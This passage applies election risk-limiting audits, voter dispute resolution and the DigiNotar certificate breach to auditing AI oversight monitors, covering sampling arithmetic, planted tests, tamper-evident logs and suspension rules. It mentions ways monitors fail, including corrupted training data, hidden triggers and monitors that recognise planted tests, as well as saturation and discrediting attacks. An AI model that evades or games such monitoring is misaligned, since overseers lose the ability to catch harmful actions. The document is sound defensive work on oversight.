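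Appel and colleagues' main example is the ballot-marking device, a touchscreen computer that prints a completed paper ballot. Suppose a hacked device changes the vote on 5 percent of ballots, 10 percent of voters check the paper carefully, and half of those notice a wrong name. One voter in 400 will then ask for a new ballot, and the other 4.75 percent of ballots will stay altered. Each altered ballot moves the margin by two votes, so together they can shift it by 9.5 percentage points. (Appel and colleagues give 9.75.) Their assumptions are not pessimistic. In a real polling place in Tennessee, half the voters never looked at the printed ballot, and in a simulated election where every ballot had an altered vote, only 6.6 percent of voters told a poll worker that something was wrong.

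An official who hears complaints from one voter in 400 has no good response, because no voter can prove what they touched on the screen. If the official voids the election, a few dishonest voters can void any future election by making the same complaint. If the official does nothing, a hacker who changed votes succeeds. An investigation might find malicious software, but it can't prove there was none. The operator of an oversight tool is in the same position if the only record of what happened is the tool's own verdict.

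According to Appel and colleagues, only one practical voting system has both properties. Voters mark paper ballots by hand, and officials store the ballots securely, count them by machine and then audit them. Someone could still hack the counting software, but that wouldn't change the paper ballots.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

A risk-limiting audit checks the machine count against a random sample of the paper. In its most efficient form, it works roughly like this:

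1. Officials commit themselves to the machine's record of every ballot and to a list of where the paper is stored.
2. People roll dice in public, and a published program turns the result into a list of ballots to inspect.
3. Auditors fetch those ballots and compare each one with the machine's record of it.
4. The auditors stop once the sample provides strong evidence that the reported winner won. Otherwise they inspect more ballots, if necessary until they have counted all of them by hand, and the hand count decides the result.

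The risk limit is the maximum chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. Suppose it is 5 percent and the machines report that Smith won by 10 percentage points. Each vote for Jones that a machine gave to Smith adds two votes to Smith's lead, so if Smith didn't win, the machines must have misread at least 5 percent of the ballots. The chance that *n* randomly chosen ballots include none of these is at most 0.95^*n*, which falls below 5 percent when *n* is 59. The number of ballots needed hardly depends on the total number of voters. Appel and colleagues give a slightly more cautious rule of thumb, 7 divided by the margin, which comes to 70 ballots for a 10-point lead and 700 for a 1-point lead.

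*MERGE* (2024) describes the rule for when auditors can't find a ballot they need. The auditors assume the missing paper is an "evil zombie ballot" that shows whatever would cast the most doubt on the result, so officials gain nothing by losing an inconvenient ballot.

The audit still depends on the paper ballots. Someone who swaps them in storage can defeat it, so *PROVIDENCE* (2022) pairs the audit with a compliance audit, which checks whether officials stored the ballots securely.

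Risk-limiting audits were once too complicated for ordinary use. Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009), in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*, tried them in four elections in 2008 and concluded that officials couldn't run them routinely on a large scale. In November 2026, Georgia began a record 20 audits, as WSB-TV reported in *Georgia election 2026* (2026). Auditors counted more than a million ballots by hand, and their count matched the reported results in 99.98 percent of "vote opportunities", according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). But Georgia adopted ballot-marking devices statewide in 2020. Where voters still used them, the audit could show that officials had counted the paper correctly, though not that the paper recorded the voters' choices.

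### Settling a complaint

An audit tests the overall result. It doesn't settle whether a particular voter who complains is telling the truth, which is the subject of *Dispute Resolution in Voting* by Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2020). They consider systems in which the authority publishes a list of the ballots it recorded, usually in encrypted form. A voter may claim to have cast a ballot that isn't on the list, or deny having cast one that is. Basin and colleagues require four guarantees:

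- A voter whose ballot the authority left out or altered can prove it to others.
- A voter can also prove that the authority recorded a ballot the voter never cast.
- By the end of the election, every voter who cast a ballot either finds it correctly recorded or has proof that the authority misbehaved.
- No one can convince others that an honest authority cheated.

The deadline is the hardest to meet, because a dishonest authority can withhold the confirmation a voter would need as proof. Basin and colleagues proved that a system can meet it only under strong assumptions, such as that certain messages always arrive. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017), a survey of the field, lists as an open question whether any voting system can settle every possible dispute with its own evidence.

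*Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) proposes a simpler kind of proof, a printed receipt that is hard to forge. If many unrelated citizens presented receipts that didn't match the published list, that alone would suggest fraud. Officials would then count the paper ballots by hand if they thought the complaints might be credible, which gives a lot of discretion to people the voters may be accusing.

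Receipts could also help against faked flaws in AI tools. Each time a watermark detector gave a verdict, it could issue a signed record with the verdict, the time, the detector's version and a hash of the image. A journalist who received a screenshot of an absurd verdict could ask for the record and check the signature. A campaign team that had doctored the screenshot couldn't produce a valid record, and an operator couldn't deny a mistake its detector had really made. Receipts wouldn't help against provoked errors, because the detector would sign those too. The proposal extrapolates from voting, and no experiments have tested it.

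### Auditing an AI monitor

An auditor can check an agent monitor much as election officials check a counting machine. The auditor draws 300 actions at random from those the monitor has cleared, and skilled reviewers examine each one. Suppose they find nothing harmful. If 1 percent of the cleared actions were harmful, the chance of a clean sample would be

0.99^300 = 0.049,

or just under 5 percent. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of the cleared actions are harmful.

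This calculation doesn't depend on the monitor's code, so the sample still measures what the monitor let through even if the monitor has bugs or an adversary corrupted its training data. If a perception hacker claims to have tampered with the monitor two years ago, the operator can respond by showing that the monitor has been letting very little through, without having to prove that nobody touched the training data.

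The argument has three requirements, and AI monitors will often fail at least one of them.

An operator who knows which actions the auditor will sample can delete the unfavorable records, so the operator should publish a hash of the complete log before anyone draws the random sample. If the log is changed later, it will no longer match the hash. If the record of a sampled action is missing, the auditor should count it as a miss, as in the rule for missing ballots. The monitor itself should not help choose the sample.

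The rechecking must be reliable. If the reviewers recognise only half of the harmful actions they see, a clean sample of 300 rules out a miss rate of 2 percent rather than 1 percent. The problem is worse if the reviewer is an AI built from the same model as the monitor, because the two may overlook the same actions, and then a larger sample won't help.

The harm must also be common enough to turn up in a sample. In the running example, the monitor checks 100,000 actions a day and only 10 are harmful. A monitor that cleared everything would still pass a 300-item audit 97 percent of the time. The table shows how large a clean sample has to be to rule out smaller numbers of misses.

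| Cleared actions checked, all harmless | Miss rate ruled out (95% confidence) | Equivalent in misses per 100,000 cleared actions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 2 |

Only the last row would be good evidence that this monitor catches most harmful actions, and it requires reviewers to examine more than a day's traffic. The method suits a hate-speech classifier on a large platform much better than a monitor for rare sabotage.

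For rare harms, the institution can plant harmful test actions and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 270 of 300, its true detection rate on actions of that kind is probably between 86 and 93 percent. But real attacks may look different from the planted ones, and a corrupted monitor might recognise the tests. Rivest and Wack saw the same weakness in testing voting machines. Appel and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software behaved properly during emissions tests and differently on the road.

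An election audit confirms an election that is over, but an institution also needs to know whether its monitor will work in the future. If somebody has hidden a trigger in the monitor and hasn't used it yet, no sample of past actions can reveal it. The institution should therefore repeat the audit and keep the original records of its agents' actions. If the monitor is found to be compromised, a replacement can review those records, which is the closest equivalent to a recount.

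Outsiders can watch a ballot count, but a company can't publish its agents' logs if they contain customers' data. It can show the logs to an outside auditor in confidence, and the public then has to trust the auditor. This is weaker than public evidence but better than trusting the company alone.

### Whether the evidence persuades anyone

A defensible system produces evidence that should convince people, but MIT Election Lab (2023) found that very little research had tested the common claim that audits increase confidence in elections.

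For the working draft *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,000 Americans. They told some participants only that a candidate had won an election, and told others that an audit had confirmed the result, in some cases after finding a difference of 0.02 or 1 percent in the vote count. Audits with a typical number of errors raised confidence slightly, if at all. Who conducted the audit and how they announced the results mattered more than how many errors they found, unless the errors were exceptionally large. This gives operators of AI oversight tools less reason to fear publishing small error rates, and a reason to hire an auditor whom their critics respect.

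An audit that checks a small sample can lose people's confidence even when the sample is large enough. Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021), in *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits*, found that 105 people living in the United States felt less confident when they learned how few ballots a risk-limiting audit inspects. A manager who hears that auditors checked 300 actions out of 100,000 may react the same way, even though 300 would be just as informative out of a million. An operator could explain why the small sample is enough, or check more actions than necessary.

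Good audit results also seem to have only a local effect. In *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence*, people who saw a graphic about one jurisdiction's audit became more confident in that jurisdiction's elections, but not in other jurisdictions' elections. Distrust spread more easily in the experiments on algorithm failures and cyberattacks. Those experiments measured different things, but an operator probably can't rely on someone else's clean audit to protect trust in its own tool.

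### DigiNotar

Web browsers rely on an older trust system that has survived a serious compromise. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate that ties its domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, a company that browser makers trust, signs the certificate after checking who controls the name. Browsers trust many authorities, and in 2011 almost any of them could issue a certificate for any site, so a break-in at one put users of every site at risk.

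In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed the attack for the Dutch government. The intruder got into the web servers on 17 June, reached the certificate-issuing part of the network on 1 July and made the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it missed one for google.com. Somebody used that certificate for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran, and it became publicly known on 28 August.

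Investigators of the DigiNotar break-in identified 531 false certificates but couldn't tell whether there were more. DigiNotar kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs. A suspicious entry was still some evidence of a break-in, but the absence of such entries didn't rule one out. The intruder might also have made certificates that looked just like genuine ones. DigiNotar could therefore no longer prove that its genuine certificates were genuine. Nikon later had the same problem with its signed photographs.

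Mozilla permanently removed DigiNotar from its Firefox browser. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons: DigiNotar had known about the false certificates for weeks without telling Mozilla, nobody knew how far the breach went, and attackers were already using the certificates. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

Mozilla contrasted this with Comodo, a larger authority that had suffered a breach earlier that year, reported it immediately and stayed on the trusted list. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the intruder at DigiNotar had left a signature also seen after the Comodo breach, so the same person may have attacked both. This makes DigiNotar and Comodo a better test of the effect of openness than Cruise and CrowdStrike. However, Comodo had also contained its breach, and removing it would have disrupted many more websites. Some readers who commented on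 Mozilla's post thought Comodo had been treated leniently because of its size. Another replied that punishing Comodo would teach authorities to hide their mistakes.

### Revocation and replaceable parts

Mozilla (2011) explained in a security advisory that removing DigiNotar from the list of trusted authorities wasn't enough, because its certificates could still pass if another authority had vouched for DigiNotar. An update therefore made Firefox reject them explicitly, but people who didn't install it remained exposed. An institution that withdraws a compromised watermark key has the same problem, because every copy of the detector must be updated to reject the key.

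The web could do without DigiNotar because other authorities could do the same job. Mozilla (2011) told affected sites to get certificates from another vendor. The change was still difficult for the Dutch government, which relied on DigiNotar for its online services, as IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reported. Hoogstraaten and colleagues wrote that the attack had eroded public trust in the certificate system as a whole. People kept using the system, though they had no real alternative.

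Browser makers can now withdraw trust more gradually. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) and related posts, Chrome and Mozilla decided to stop trusting certificates that the authority Entrust issued after November 2024, because of concerns about its compliance with security standards. The cutoff did not affect older certificates, and Entrust arranged for another authority to supply new ones. A cutoff like this wouldn't have been safe with DigiNotar, whose false certificates were already in circulation.

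An institution can make its AI tools replaceable by keeping a second monitor ready to read the same logs. This makes a discrediting attack more likely to succeed against any one monitor, since managers drop a tool more quickly when they have another. But the adversary gains much less, because monitoring continues.

### Public logs

Removing DigiNotar punished one authority without making it easier to catch the next. Ben Laurie, a Google engineer, presented a remedy in *Certificate Transparency*, and the Internet Engineering Task Force published a technical specification for it. Under that scheme, IETF's *Certificate Transparency*, authorities record certificates in public logs:

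1. The authority prepares a draft certificate and sends it to a log.
2. The log's operator returns a signed, timestamped promise to include it.
3. The authority attaches the promise to the finished certificate.
4. A browser that enforces the scheme rejects certificates without such promises.
5. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

Anyone can add entries under the log's rules, but removing or changing them can be detected. The operator regularly publishes a signed hash that summarises the whole log. Anyone who saved an earlier hash can check that the later log still contains everything the earlier one did, so people don't have to trust the operator. DigiNotar's intruder could tamper with DigiNotar's own records, but could not have done the same to a log that other people ran and copied.

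The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and they expose one only if somebody checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, an authority called Fina issued twelve unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to Cloudflare. Cloudflare, a large internet security company, had good reason to watch the logs, but it learned of the certificates from outsiders in September 2025. It found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

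A similar log for an AI monitor could hold daily hashes of the monitor's decisions and of its program. The operator couldn't rewrite the record after an embarrassing failure, and an outsider could check a claim that somebody had secretly replaced the monitor. Only the samples and planted tests, not the log, can show whether the original program was any good.

### Error rates published in advance

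A published error rate protects an operator as OpenAI's advance warning that no detector is foolproof does, but it is more useful because outsiders can test it. If the published miss rate is 10 percent, a critic who tries 200 harmful actions of the kind the operator tested should find about 20 misses. A result of 18 supports the published rate, while 60 refutes it.

The evidence for this practice is indirect but reasonably encouraging. Jaffe and colleagues found that people tolerate small errors in an election when the right candidate wins. In the vaccine experiments, openness increased trust but reduced acceptance of the vaccine. The American election experiments give no reason to add a warning about hostile critics.

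Detailed error rates can also guide attackers. If a published table shows that a classifier misses 5 percent of dangerous requests in English and 40 percent in Zulu, attackers can see which language to use. The operator could publish only the overall rate and give the breakdown to auditors until it has fixed the weakness, but in the meantime it should at least tell customers who use the classifier for Zulu not to rely on it for that language.

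### Rules for suspension and return

An institution can decide before any scandal what evidence will lead it to suspend a tool, who will judge that evidence, what will replace the tool, and what conditions the tool must meet to be reinstated. If it decides whether to suspend the tool during a scandal, it will be under pressure from whoever is loudest.

Suppose a company plants 300 harmful actions every month and suspends its monitor if it catches fewer than 240 of them. A monitor that catches 90 percent of such actions has less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing the test, while one whose detection rate has fallen to 70 percent will almost certainly fail. The company could also require a repaired monitor to pass two fresh tests before it returns to use, and have human reviewers and a second monitor take over until then.

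The choice of trigger matters because an adversary will try to set it off. Burglars can already trigger the police rule on repeated false alarms, and an adversary could do the same with a rule based on newspaper stories or the total number of complaints. Planted tests are safer because outsiders can't add to them. The company can publish the threshold, but it has to keep the test actions secret.

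Rules set in advance also help officials who fear blame, because if a monitor passes its test and later misses something, they can point to a rule that everyone accepted before the scandal. One reader objected that Mozilla had acted as "judge, jury and executioner" over DigiNotar. Daniel Veditz replied for Mozilla that DigiNotar had no right to a place in its browser and that removing it was the only remedy for users. He was probably right about the urgency, but a certificate authority that knew the rules in advance would have had less reason to complain about the process.

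The only evidence for suspension rules comes from cases such as DigiNotar and Entrust. No experiments have tested whether institutions follow the rules under pressure. A rule will also sometimes be wrong, for example when an operator learns of a serious flaw that the monthly test doesn't cover. The operator shouldn't have to wait for the test, so the rule needs an emergency exception, but an adversary can try to create an emergency to trigger it.

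### Independent incident review

The Dutch government's emergency response team first judged that DigiNotar's government certificates were safe because the company issued them separately. At the government's request, Mozilla exempted those certificates when it removed DigiNotar from its list of trusted issuers. Within days, the government audited DigiNotar and withdrew its assessment, and Mozilla ended the exemption. Hoogstraaten and colleagues later found that the intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed certificates, including the one used for government certificates.

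The case is good evidence that a compromised organisation can't reliably judge the extent of its own compromise, even when it is honest. It also shows that having independent investigators isn't enough, since they had to work with logs that the intruder had altered. A reviewer of an AI incident needs records that neither the monitor nor the agent could have changed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes separately from the agency that regulates airlines, and publishes its findings. A similar body for AI oversight tools could say whether a failure was accidental, provoked or greatly exaggerated, and people who distrust the operator might believe it. Attackers would also learn from its reports what had worked, so it would be sensible to withhold technical details until operators had repaired the flaw.

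### Several layers

If one monitor misses 10 percent of harmful actions and another independently misses 10 percent, only 1 percent get past both. If the two have exactly the same blind spots, 10 percent still get past. The second monitor also adds its own false alarms, so layering monitors can make an oversight saturation attack easier if any one of them can send an item to reviewers.

Layers of oversight protect an institution's reputation because no single failure contradicts everything it has claimed. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. His team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If someone publishes a case that such a monitor missed, it doesn't contradict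 anything the company has promised, and the company has a reason to improve the monitor rather than drop it.

The statement is the team's own judgment and doesn't include an error rate that outsiders could test. How much protection the monitors add depends on whether they fail on different cases from Anthropic's other safeguards, and the statement doesn't show that they do. Calling a tool secondary may also lead busy staff to ignore its warnings. The arithmetic for independent layers is sound, but the claim that they preserve trust rests on a few cases and hasn't been tested experimentally.

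### Handling reports of flaws

A report of a flaw is most useful when someone other than the critic can reproduce it. An operator can ask critics for the exact input, the verdict, the version of the tool and the number of attempts. It should also promise to reply by a fixed date. If the operator says the report is wrong, it should publish enough information for an outsider to check that claim. Some multi-key and image-bound watermarks make such checks easier by distinguishing a probable forgery from an ordinary match.

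DigiNotar and Comodo are the best evidence for telling affected people quickly. The case for asking critics to wait before publishing is less certain. Security researchers often give companies about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, so that attackers who don't already know how the attack works can't learn it from them. Meanwhile, customers go on relying on a tool that the operator knows is faulty, and an operator that wants to avoid bad publicity will always ask for more time. It seems fair to set a fixed deadline and give customers a short warning that doesn't explain how the attack works.

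Some kinds of openness don't have this drawback. Georgia can publish its whole audit procedure in advance because nobody can predict the dice rolls used to pick the sample, and by the time the dice are rolled it is too late to change the machine's records to match. Certificate logs do help attackers, who search them for targets, because they reveal the names of new websites, including some that their owners would rather not advertise. An operator of an AI monitor should therefore publish how it draws its samples and what past audits found, but keep secret the planted tests it still intends to use and the contents of its logs.
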